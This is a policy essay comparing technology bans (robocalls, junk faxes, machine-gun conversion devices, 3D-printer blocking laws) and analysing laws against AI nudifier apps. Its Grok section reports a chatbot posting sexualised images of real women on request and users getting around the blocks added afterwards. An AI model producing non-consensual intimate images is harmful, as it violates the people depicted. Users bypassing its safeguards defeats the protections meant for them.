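Suppose a caller makes $100 on each sale. If each call costs 20 cents, one call in 500 has to produce a sale for the campaign to break even. At one cent a call, one in 10,000 is enough. These figures are invented, but a price drop that large can make frauds and sales of worthless products profitable when they would have lost money on the old network.

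Complaints rose quickly. The older figures below come from the FTC's testimony and annual reports, and those from 2021 onward come from the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). The FTC's fiscal years end in September.

| Period | Robocall complaints per month (average) |
|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 63,000 |
| Late 2012 | 200,000 |
| Fiscal 2017 | 375,000 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 286,000 |
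| Fiscal 2024 | 92,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 133,000 |

The 2009 robocall ban lost ground almost from the start, as complaints tripled within three years. The penalties were large on paper. In 2018 the FCC fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, $120 million for making more than 96 million calls in three months that showed false numbers. At $500 a call, the people he called could in theory have claimed about $48 billion. But a court can take only what a defendant owns. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

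Private suits continued to work against companies that could be found. In 2017 a judge ordered the satellite broadcaster Dish Network to pay about $61 million because one of its dealers had called people on the registry. Between 9,400 and 12,100 organisations a year consulted the registry from 2021 to 2025, presumably to avoid calling the numbers on it. The law still restrains identifiable firms with assets, but most illegal calls come from people who can't be identified and have no assets.

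### Authenticating the caller

In December 2019 Congress ordered telephone companies to authenticate callers' numbers. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature indicating whether it knows the customer and whether the customer has the right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Large carriers had to do this on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021, and most smaller ones by mid-2023. But older equipment drops the signature, and a careless or dishonest company can vouch for a robocaller.

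Authentication also helps regulators find and act against the company that let a call into the network. In July 2022 the FCC told American carriers to stop accepting traffic from eight small providers that were carrying calls about car warranties. It later reported that those calls had fallen by 99%. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 companies from the list of providers whose calls others may accept.

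Robocall complaints fell by about two-thirds between fiscal 2021 and 2024, which fits the timing of these measures. But YouMail, a company that blocks robocalls, estimates that Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls each year from 2021 to 2024, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. The total rose from 2022 to 2023 even though the warranty calls had almost stopped, so other callers apparently replaced them.

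The FTC was counting complaints when it announced that unwanted calls were about 48% lower in fiscal 2025 than in 2021, and people may be complaining less because they notice fewer of the calls. Phones now silence or label many suspicious calls, and in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey eight in ten Americans said they generally did not answer unknown numbers. Based on YouMail's estimate of robocalls, there was roughly one complaint for every 50,000 in 2024, so a small shift in people's willingness to complain could change the FTC's figure a lot.

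Even by that measure, the recovery has stalled. Robocall complaints rose 46% in fiscal 2025, to 1.6 million. They trended upward during the year, according to *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025*, a blog post by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. Complaints are still far below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026), but they are at about twice the rate of late 2009.

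### Calls in an AI voice

Two days before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had commissioned it, and the man who made the recording said it cost him about a dollar. Within three weeks the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act, so callers need consent to use them and recipients can sue if they didn't give it. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million that September. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges.

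The FCC could act quickly because Congress had written a broad definition 33 years earlier. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A judge would probably reach the same result from the word "artificial", but defendants can now argue otherwise.

Callers who can fake their numbers have no more reason to obey this rule than they had to obey the older ones, and AI gives them more to gain from breaking it, because a voice agent, unlike a recording, can answer questions and keep a doubtful customer talking. AI may also distort the complaint figures, which rely on recipients to report whether a call was a robocall or came from a live caller. Some of the 802,000 live callers reported in fiscal 2025 may have been voice agents.

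### Junk faxes

The 1991 Act also banned unsolicited advertisements by fax, with the same $500 for each breach. In the early 1990s these faxes tied up office machines and used the recipient's paper. Lawyers were eager to bring cases under the ban. In 2001 a Georgia court ordered a Hooters restaurant to pay nearly $12 million for advertisements that a marketing firm had faxed to 1,321 people, and the restaurant filed for bankruptcy.

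Fax senders were easier to find than robocallers. The law required each page to identify the sender, recipients had the evidence on paper, and a local restaurant's advertisement is useless without its name and address. A caller selling fake debt relief can avoid naming any company until the victim has agreed to pay. Claims over faxes were therefore much more likely to be paid, even though the same Act set the same damages for both.

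The law is only part of the reason junk faxes disappeared from most people's lives. Offices stopped using fax machines, and advertisers moved to email, which is cheaper and falls under a weaker 2003 statute that generally doesn't let individuals sue over illegal junk email. Medical offices still use faxes and still sue over unwanted ones. The 2025 Supreme Court case about the FCC's authority began with advertisements faxed to a chiropractic clinic.

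### Machine guns before the conversion devices

The federal restrictions on machine guns, which fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger, lasted much longer. The National Firearms Act of 1934 let civilians keep owning them but required registration and put a $200 tax on each transfer. The tax was about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun, or roughly $4,800 in today's money.

Congress never raised the tax on machine guns, and by 1986 inflation had reduced its value to about an eighth of what it had been. That year Congress closed the registry to new civilian machine guns. Owners could still sell guns registered before the ban, and about 180,000 remain on the civilian market. Because that supply is fixed, buyers now often pay tens of thousands of dollars for one, so price again limits ownership as the tax once did.

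Owners have very rarely used registered guns in crime. The director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, testified in 1984 that such crimes were too few to be a law enforcement problem. The usual count is two murders since 1934, one of them by an Ohio police officer in 1988. The count may be incomplete because nobody has kept a systematic record, but even ten would be very few in ninety years.

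People willing to submit fingerprints, pass a background check and wait for approval are unusually law-abiding, so registered owners' record is weak evidence of how everyone else behaves. Some criminals did use unregistered machine guns, notably in Miami's drug wars around 1980, but automatic fire remained rare in American crime for decades. An illegal machine gun was hard to get or make, the maximum sentence was ten years, and an ordinary semi-automatic pistol worked just as well for most crimes.

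### The spread of conversion devices

A small part, often called a switch, can make some semi-automatic pistols fire automatically. Federal law treats the part as a machine gun, even when it isn't fitted to a pistol. Switches existed in the 1990s, but few Americans had one. In the 2010s foreign websites began selling them cheaply and mailing them to American buyers, and then cheap 3D printers let people make them at home.

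ATF recovered 814 devices from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021, according to beSpacific's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)*, a repost of an NPR summary. In a separate series in ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, the number of devices that police recovered in crimes and submitted for tracing rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023.

Neither series measures how many devices are in circulation. The tracing count fell to 148 in 2020 and then rose again, probably because of changes in reporting more than changes in use. North Dakota, with fewer than 800,000 people, accounted for 980 of the 11,088 devices traced over the five years, almost as many as Texas. A few large seizures or one diligent agency could explain the state's total. ATF attributes the national rise partly to greater police awareness, and CBS News reports that the agency added a tracing category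 for the devices in 2023.

Gunshot sensors are some check on this, because they do not depend on officers recognising a small piece of metal or plastic. ShotSpotter, which runs networks of them in American cities, detected about 400 incidents of automatic fire in 2019 and 5,600 in 2021, CNN reported. The company was adding cities during those years, but not nearly fast enough to produce a fourteenfold increase, so most of the growth was probably real.

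The users were also younger than the typical collector of registered guns. Of the possessors whose age police knew, 32% were under 25. Long sentences did not deter them. ATF describes two men who made guns with 3D printers and were sentenced to 46 and 71 months. The second man's weapons included a conversion device.

Federal agencies have pursued both suppliers and users. In September 2024 prosecutors in Boston announced the seizure of more than 350 web addresses that sold the devices or silencers from China. In Oklahoma, ATF and prosecutors trained nearly 500 Oklahoma City police officers to recognise the parts. But sellers can easily replace a seized website, and someone who prints the part at home doesn't need a seller.

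### Suits and laws aimed at pistol makers

States and cities have turned to suing the pistol's maker, a supplier they can still find. Chicago sued Glock in March 2024, and the attorneys general of New Jersey and Minnesota followed in December. They argue that the company knew how easily criminals could convert its pistols and declined to redesign them. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that other people commit, so the plaintiffs rely on exceptions, including one for companies that break state laws on selling and marketing guns.

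California passed a law against the design itself. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect* (2026) reports that dealers have been barred since July 1, 2026 from selling semi-automatic pistols that are easy to convert into machine guns, and that New York, Connecticut and Maryland have passed similar laws. In October 2025, days after California's governor signed the law, Glock announced that it would drop many of its models and introduce a new series. Glock said it was simplifying its range, but the timing suggests that the law influenced the decision.

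The Justice Department sued California on the day the state's Glock ban took effect. It argues that the Second Amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes (Reason, *The DOJ challenges Virginia's 'assault firearm' law and California's Glock ban*, 2026). In July a judge refused to halt the ban (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026). Later that month the department asked for an injunction (Knighton, *DOJ Files for Injunction Against California's Glock Ban*, 2026).

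If the law survives, it will take a long time to have much effect. *Historic Victory for Gun Safety* (2025), a statement by Everytown, which campaigned for the law, notes that current owners may keep their pistols. Americans own millions of them, and a pistol can last for decades.

### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

New York and California have also passed laws aimed at 3D printers themselves, following the example of copiers that reject banknotes. New York's governor signed its law in May 2026. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* quotes the law's definition of blocking technology, which must stop a print job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Lieb (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close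 matches. The requirement starts no earlier than 2029, and will be delayed further if an expert group finds that it isn't yet feasible.

California's governor signed its version, AB 2047, on September 26, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). An earlier text would have required manufacturers to act by March 2029. Under the final text, the timeline starts when ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, publishes a standard for the software. The state's justice department then has two years to adopt its own rules, and manufacturers get more time after that, according to Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026). The law exempts existing printers, according to Morales's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026).

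Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, writes for the printing trade and thinks the condition makes the law meaningless. He argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects, so no reliable test is possible and ASTM will never publish one. A manager at Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is ready. Each has a commercial reason for his view. The doubts of the head of the Association of 3D Printing are more interesting, because his group supports both states' legislation. He told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

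The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the software would let manufacturers collect users' data, and that New York's working group has no duty to meet in public or protect consumers. It also warns that the software would block lawful prints, such as pipes and S-shaped wall hooks. In a made-up example where one job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly stops 1% of everything else, it would stop about 105 lawful jobs for every gun part. A filter would have to be extremely accurate to avoid this problem. The National Rifle Association argues that Americans have a constitutional right to make their own guns.

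Gun parts lack the standard appearance that makes banknotes easy to detect, and people who design illegal ones want the software to miss them. A hobbyist can also build a printer from common components, as EFF points out. Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* makes the strongest argument for the laws, suggesting that two such large states could push manufacturers to build the software into every printer they sell. That might stop teenagers who download a file and press print, even if it didn't stop skilled makers.

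### What failed first

In both cases, breaking the law first became cheaper. Internet calling made a robocall almost free, and overseas sellers made automatic fire cheap without changing the price of a registered machine gun. The same changes made tracing harder, because the new suppliers were abroad or, with home printing, people needed no supplier. Penalties made little difference. Congress raised the maximum for robocalls in 2019, and the ten-year sentence for machine guns had been in place all along.

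How long a ban had worked did not indicate how quickly it would fail. Restrictions on machine guns had worked fairly well for more than eighty years when recoveries of conversion devices began to climb. Six or seven years later, the devices were a national problem. Robocall complaints tripled in three years. Lawmakers responded much more slowly. Large carriers did not have to authenticate calls until almost nine years after complaints had tripled, and the printer rules will start at least twelve years after the rise in conversion devices began.

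Violations are therefore a late warning. In both cases, falling prices and new kinds of supplier were visible earlier. Similarly, watches that listen all day are visible now, although no one can yet say how they have affected the ban on recording strangers.

No remedy has restored the earlier level of control. The most effective ones regulated a new set of companies, such as the small telephone providers behind the warranty calls, and even there other callers took over. The 1986 freeze made up for a tax that was losing its effect, but it covered few guns, and those were already registered. Eavesdropping on mobile calls became rare again only when the telephone companies replaced the whole network with one that ordinary scanners could not decode. Doing the same for machine guns would mean making pistols that no cheap part can convert and retiring the millions already sold.

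## Which conditions separate lasting bans from failed ones

The law lost control of robocalls and machine guns when new suppliers appeared, but some bans never worked and others still do. The table compares fifteen bans, and its last column shows how many years each one held, up to 2026. For face search and phone hacking, the count starts when offenders first had a serious reason to fear the law.

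| Ban | Victim notices | Offender traceable | Solvent defendants | Few vendors | Separable product | Strong demand | Lawful substitute | Outcome | Years it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretapping, 1934 | Rarely | Yes, many advertised | Some | No | Devices unregulated | Yes | Hidden microphones | Failed | 0 |
| US tapping for hire, 1968 | Rarely | Yes, if advertising | Licence at stake | Yes, phone companies | Mostly | Yes, later less | Taping one's own calls | Held | 58 |
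| Sound on US shop cameras, 1968 | Rarely | Yes, fixed premises | Yes | Several makers | Yes, a setting | Modest | Silent video | Mostly held | 58 |
| UK voicemail hacking | Rarely | Yes, by call records | Yes | Yes, phone companies | Yes, remote access | Yes | Ordinary reporting | Failed, then ended | About 15 |
| Signal jammers | Rarely | Only with equipment | Rarely | Unclear | Yes | Some drivers | Unclear | Leaky in Europe | Unclear |
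| Face search, Illinois, 2008 | Rarely | Yes, if in US | Large firms | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Scans with consent | Held for large firms | 11 |
| US phone spyware | Rarely | Seldom | Few | About 20 products | Yes | Yes | None | Failed online | 0 |
| Home copying of banknotes | If they check | Unclear | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Weak | None | Fakes stayed rare | 22 |
| US cellular scanners, 1994 | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes, by frequency | Some hobbyists | Other frequencies | Partly held | 14 |
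| US workplace polygraphs, 1988 | Always | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Modest | Written tests | Held | 38 |
| Fetal sex tests, India, 1996 | Nobody complains | Rarely | Doctors | No | No | Yes | More births | Mostly failed | 0 |
| Fetal sex tests, South Korea, 1987 | Nobody complains | Rarely | Doctors | No | No | Yes, later less | More births | Failed, then unneeded | Unclear |
| US robocalls, 1991 | Always | No longer | Rarely now | No longer | No | Yes | Calls with consent | Decayed | About 18 |
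| US junk faxes, 1991 | Always | Yes, sender printed | Often | No | No | Until email | Email | Held, then obsolete | 35 |
| US machine guns, 1934 | Always | Registered owners | Registered owners | No longer | No longer | Weak | Semi-automatics | Decayed | About 80 |

### What the lasting bans have in common

Some pairs of cases are especially useful to compare because they share a law or a technology. The 1991 Act covered both junk faxes and robocalls, and the fax ban held better because its offenders were easier to find and sue. Title III covers both shop microphones and phone spyware, but shops have fixed addresses and only a mild interest in recording sound, while many spyware sellers are abroad and their customers badly want the product.

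Across all the cases, strength of demand best separates lasting bans from failed ones. Of the eight bans that faced strong demand, six failed or decayed. The exceptions are the bans on wiretapping for hire after 1968, where divorce reform later removed some of the demand, and on face search by large firms. Of the seven bans that faced weaker demand, people seem to have flouted only the one on jammers from the start, although home printing of banknotes also grew. This pattern is partly circular, because people judge demand partly by how much lawbreaking they see, but surveys and birth records give separate evidence of demand in India and South Korea.

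Lasting bans also depended on someone whom the law could find and who had something to lose. Shops and employers could pay damages, and a detective could forfeit a licence. Where users were hard to catch, as with scanners, the manufacturer filled this role. *Elephants and mice revisited* (Swire, 2005), a paper on internet law, uses "elephants" for large organisations that courts can always reach and "mice" for small, mobile offenders. It argues that stopping one mouse is hard and that there is rarely only one. Robocallers and spyware sellers fit the description of mice.

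Two cases complicate the distinction between large, visible offenders and small, hidden ones. The British newspaper publishers were large, but they concealed their journalists' hacking for more than a decade. Private detectives were small operators, but their advertisements made them easy to find.

A lasting ban needs someone with a reason to enforce it, as well as offenders who can be found. The authorities could have found many of the wiretappers of the 1950s and, later, more of the phone hackers, and Texas left its law on face data unenforced for years. The table has no column for an enforcer's motive, but a lack of motive explains the failure of the 1934 law, and much of the failure to stop phone hacking, better than any condition in the table. Letting victims sue can give someone a reason to enforce a law, though in Illinois that took seven years.

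### Conditions that can replace one another

A ban is more likely to last if victims notice violations, but the ban on wiretapping for hire has lasted without victims noticing, and the ban on robocalls failed even though they did. Other people can also notice violations, such as a worker asked to take a polygraph test, an installer asked to switch on a microphone, or a law firm with its own engineers.

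A lasting ban doesn't require a small number of vendors either. The polygraph ban worked by targeting employers directly, and the fax ban by targeting advertisers who used ordinary machines. Vendors matter most when the law can't reach users, because controlling vendors can then replace tracing them. This worked for scanners, and briefly for warranty calls, where the targets were the small telephone companies that carried the calls.

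The vendors' motives matter as well as their number. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither commit nor chiefly benefit from, but might be able to prevent. Printer makers fit that description, but spyware sellers don't, so a ban on spyware needs a real threat of punishment.

Controlling a technology through its vendors requires a product that can be separated from lawful uses, so ultrasound machines and ordinary phones are poor targets for this approach. If the law acts on users instead, as it did with faxes, the machine can have any number of lawful uses.

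Lawful substitutes can make up for weak penalties because people then gain less by breaking the law. But a substitute may do the same harm, as hidden microphones did before 1968 and written honesty tests may have done after 1988. Concern for reputation can also deter firms in place of liability, but only firms that have a reputation to protect.

Two conditions therefore come closest to being necessary for a lasting ban. The first is that the banned technology offers only a modest gain over the lawful alternative. The second is that somebody can find and penalize the offender or supplier, and has a reason to do so. A ban may survive without the first condition when the second is very strong. Both conditions also have to last, and changes in technology ended the second for robocalls.

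### Conditions in the published literature

Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists features that helped institutions hold back from a technology in the past: distant and uncertain benefits, no profitable uses along the way, ownership by a single institution, or public dislike. Single ownership resembles having few vendors, and public dislike resembles the norms that made Korean parents stop selecting sons. The first two features are almost entirely missing from the cases in the table. For example, a jealous spouse who installs spyware benefits from it the same evening.

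Most of Maas's examples are large projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet, but one is closer to private conduct. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Shops that leave their microphones off without checking whether they could lawfully use them behave somewhat similarly. A belief about the law can restrain people who have never read it. This may make a ban last longer, but it also means that a few well-publicised exceptions could weaken it.

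AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that social norms are strongest when enforceable regulation backs them, and that regulators lean towards refusal because people blame them for disasters but give them little credit for benefits. Norms also vary by place, as the contrast between nuclear power in France and Italy shows, and they can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The norm against face search could collapse in the same way if a respected company offers it first.

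Two features of those cases make them easier to suppress than cheap private use. First, the people who gave up the technology may have captured only part of its value. AI Impacts counts uncertainty about who could have captured the value as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Much of the benefit of a nuclear plant is cleaner air for other people, so a builder who gives it up loses less than society does. Someone who secretly records a rival keeps the whole gain, while the rival bears the harm.

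The second condition is price. Because of opposition to nuclear plants, engineers built fewer of them and learned less about building them cheaply, which helped keep the technology expensive. Bans on eavesdropping could not keep the devices expensive, because microphones, radios and phones have enormous lawful markets that drove their prices down. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Nearly all the bans in the table began after the technology was in use.

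Weapons provide the largest set of comparisons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that restraint depends on whether states want it and whether they can manage it. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Restraint is easier to manage if the rule is clear, states can follow it in practice and see whether others do, and few countries have to agree. Their appendix rates 44 attempts at arms control since antiquity. By a simple count, 25 were successful or generally so, four were partly successful, six failed, and six were short-lived or later abandoned. The outcomes of the other three are unknown.

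That is a success rate of 61% among the 41 with known results, but it would be a mistake to expect as much from a ban on private use of a cheap technology. Several of the successes kept weapons out of places where few states had much use for them, such as the moon and Antarctica, and Scharre and Lamberth note that many of the weapons states gave up were not very effective. The tally also counts the ban on cluster munitions as generally successful, though countries that never signed it have gone on using them.

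Some of their other findings don't transfer well to private conduct either. They find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on its success, because states hold back for fear that the enemy will respond in kind. Few shoppers can deter a shop by recording it in return, so the threat of damages has to do so instead. They also find that complete bans outlast rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. With wiretapping, the complete ban of 1934 failed, while the 1968 law, which let police tap with a judge's approval, lasted. That may be because the 1968 exception named a class of users and made them ask first. The failed rules on submarines and bombing left the decision to a commander in the middle of a war.

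Two of the 44 attempts concern guns in private hands. Japan's shoguns effectively stopped the production of firearms, a policy that lasted about 250 years, while Henry VIII's restrictions on who could own firearms in England lasted about twenty. The two cases differ in many other ways, so they are only weak evidence that controls on makers last longer than controls on owners.

Among published cases, encryption is the closest to the problem of cheap software. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND study, describes how the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The vendors were identifiable companies, but banking and online shopping greatly increased lawful demand, and foreign firms took customers from American ones. The government largely dismantled the controls within a few years of a critical 1996 report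 from the National Academies. The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users still obtained it. The controls also led engineers to build deliberately weakened encryption into standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting flaws in 2023.

Much of the writing on AI focuses instead on agreements between governments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews lessons from the failed Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One lesson is that rivals will not see a deal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that limits the computing power used in training and moves large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This treats AI as a costly project with few participants. But the paper notes that if catastrophically dangerous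 models already existed, even small clusters able to run them would need monitoring, which is much closer to policing cheap private use.

### Limits of the comparison

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and fifteen cases can cover at most fifteen of them, so several rules would fit the table equally well. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to call an offender untraceable because nobody traced him. The cases are not fully independent, since three of them stem from Title III. The published lists have the same problem and are smaller. AI Impacts has investigated three cases of resisted technology and names eleven more that it considers plausible.

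Causes also changed at the same time, as divorce reform and Title III did in New York, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ten of the fifteen bans are American, and some of the success came from fixed damages and class actions, so the same rules might achieve less in countries that lack these.

Writers choose cases because they are well known, which can bias the sample in either direction. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that history under-records restraint, because people remember failures of arms control but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Secret violations have the opposite effect, because they make failed bans look successful. As AI Impacts points out, the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, so for a time it would have looked like a case of successful restraint.

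These errors could be large. Suppose governments have tried 100 bans and 30 worked. If historians remember a third of the successes and nine-tenths of the failures, they will know of 10 successes and 63 failures and conclude that bans work 14% of the time. If they remember everything but mistake a fifth of the failures for successes because the offenders hid well, they will conclude that bans work 44% of the time.

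Covert use is the more serious worry for the two longest-running bans that still hold, on wiretapping for hire and on sound recording in shops, because victims rarely notice a breach. It is much less of a worry for the polygraph ban.

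## AI apps that make fake sexual images

Governments are now trying to suppress a cheap AI capability that millions of people already use. Apps known as nudifiers turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude picture or sexual video of them. Making fake pornography used to take technical skill and a lot of footage of the victim, so the early targets were mostly prominent women. By 2023 a single photograph was enough, and girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had made fake nudes of them, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

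### The businesses behind the apps

The most detailed survey of the trade is *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group. ISD researchers searched the open web in March 2026 and found 181 sites, which together had about 40 million visitors a month that winter. Some visitors came for harmless reasons, because the sample includes face-swapping and general image-editing sites with weak safeguards. The total also leaves out phone apps and Telegram bots, though ISD counted at least 36 of the bots. Many services give away a few images and then charge a dollar or less for each one.

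Far fewer people run these sites than you would expect from the number of sites. ISD examined 28 of the busier ones and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator. It could identify only 14 companies, in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest sites has a company in England and another in Belize, and its terms of service are governed by Estonian law.

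Lakatos and Mantzarlis's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (July 2025) reviewed 85 nudifier sites. Indicator, which published the review, estimated the trade was worth up to $36 million a year. Divided evenly among the 85 sites, that is at most about $420,000 each.

The operators depend on much larger companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that users could sign in to 53 with a Google account. ISD saw no sign that such suppliers knew what they were supporting. It thinks a few of them acting together could disrupt much of the trade, though a site can quickly move to another host. Payment firms have less control than you might expect from the card logos on the sites, because some card payments pass through cryptocurrency companies that banks find hard to monitor.

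Advertising accounts for few visits to the busiest nudifier sites, although Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025. In ISD's figures for the ten busiest sites, 2.7% of visits came from display advertising, 3.6% from social media and 25% from search engines. More than half were direct, which suggests that many users already knew the address. Removing advertisements would probably do more to stop new users from starting than to stop existing ones.

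The sites typically run on general-purpose image models that developers have released for anyone to download. A developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops.

### Laws against users, vendors and platforms

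Most early laws punished people who shared the images. Newer ones also apply to the firms that supply the tools and the platforms that carry the images.

| Measure | Start date | Acts on | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK sharing offence | January 2024 | User | Bans sharing intimate images, including fakes, without consent |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | May 2025 | User | Bans publishing them |
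| California's AB 621 | January 2026 | Vendor and its suppliers | Lets victims sue those who knowingly help |
| UK creation offence | February 2026 | User | Bans making or requesting them |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | May 2026 | Platform | Requires removal within 48 hours |
| UK supply offence | June 2026 | Vendor | Bans making or supplying the tools |
| UK removal duty | Became law April 2026 | Platform | Requires removal within 48 hours |
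| EU ban | December 2, 2026 | Vendor and professional users | Bans selling or using the systems |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, real or fake, without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Digital rights groups object that people could use false requests to remove lawful material, since a platform has little time to check and faces no penalty for removing too much.

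The Act does little about the apps themselves. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it has not published anything, and a site that only returns the image to its user is probably not a platform under the Act. Nearly every American state has a law against some sexual deepfakes, but these too mostly punish sharing. California's AB 621 goes further and can also hold a firm liable if it keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does.

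Britain has legislated against users, vendors and platforms. Parliament created the offence of making or requesting a fake intimate image in 2025, but ministers brought it into force only after the Grok controversy, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes or supplies a tool for creating such images faces up to three years in prison, unless they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. Directors who consent to the offence are also liable. A hosting company is liable only if it knows it is storing such a tool and fails to remove it promptly. The offence also covers British companies that act abroad, so the operator with companies in England and Belize can't escape it by moving its servers. A separate offence covers AI models adapted to make images of child abuse.

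The EU ban, an amendment to the AI Act reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids selling a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also forbids selling a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. This is broader than the American ban on eavesdropping devices, which permits products with mainly innocent uses. An image editor with no safeguards could be illegal in the EU even if most customers use it only to edit holiday photos.

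The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Act's duties on users do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore comes under his own country's criminal law, if it covers him. The ban has no exemption for open-source software, though the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that what a developer can reasonably do about misuse depends on how it released the system.

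### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, where the women and their followers could see them. ISD searched X for requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. Most were from roughly the two weeks before January 11.

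The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of Grok's pictures and estimated that it had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so Euronews (2026) probably overstates how explicit the images were when it describes them as millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images of women and children.

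X limited the feature to paying customers on January 9 and added blocks on undressing people on January 14. In the days between, Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. The new British offence of creating fake sexual images can't have caused the change because it took effect on February 6. The most likely explanation is pressure on an identifiable company with a worldwide business, which Ofcom already had the power to fine.

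The nonprofit AI Forensics found that users could get around the blocks, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*. By spring, ISD concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped producing what people asked for in these posts. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Thousands of people were still asking two months after the blocks, even though Grok usually refused, so the drop was due more to the refusals than to any loss of interest. Some of the people who stopped asking may have moved to a nudifier.

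The episode also helped bring about the EU ban, but the ban would not cover all the images Grok made. It applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it usually does not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini.

### What the measures have achieved

App stores provide the clearest before-and-after evidence. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, though many probably wanted ordinary picture editing. The stores deleted most of them. In March ISD searched again, using the terms these apps use to advertise, and still found many. In June the same search found none. The search would miss general editing apps that can do the same thing without advertising it, so the stores have probably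 removed the openly advertised apps more thoroughly than the capability itself. The June search came before the British supply offence and the EU ban took effect, though both were already on the way.

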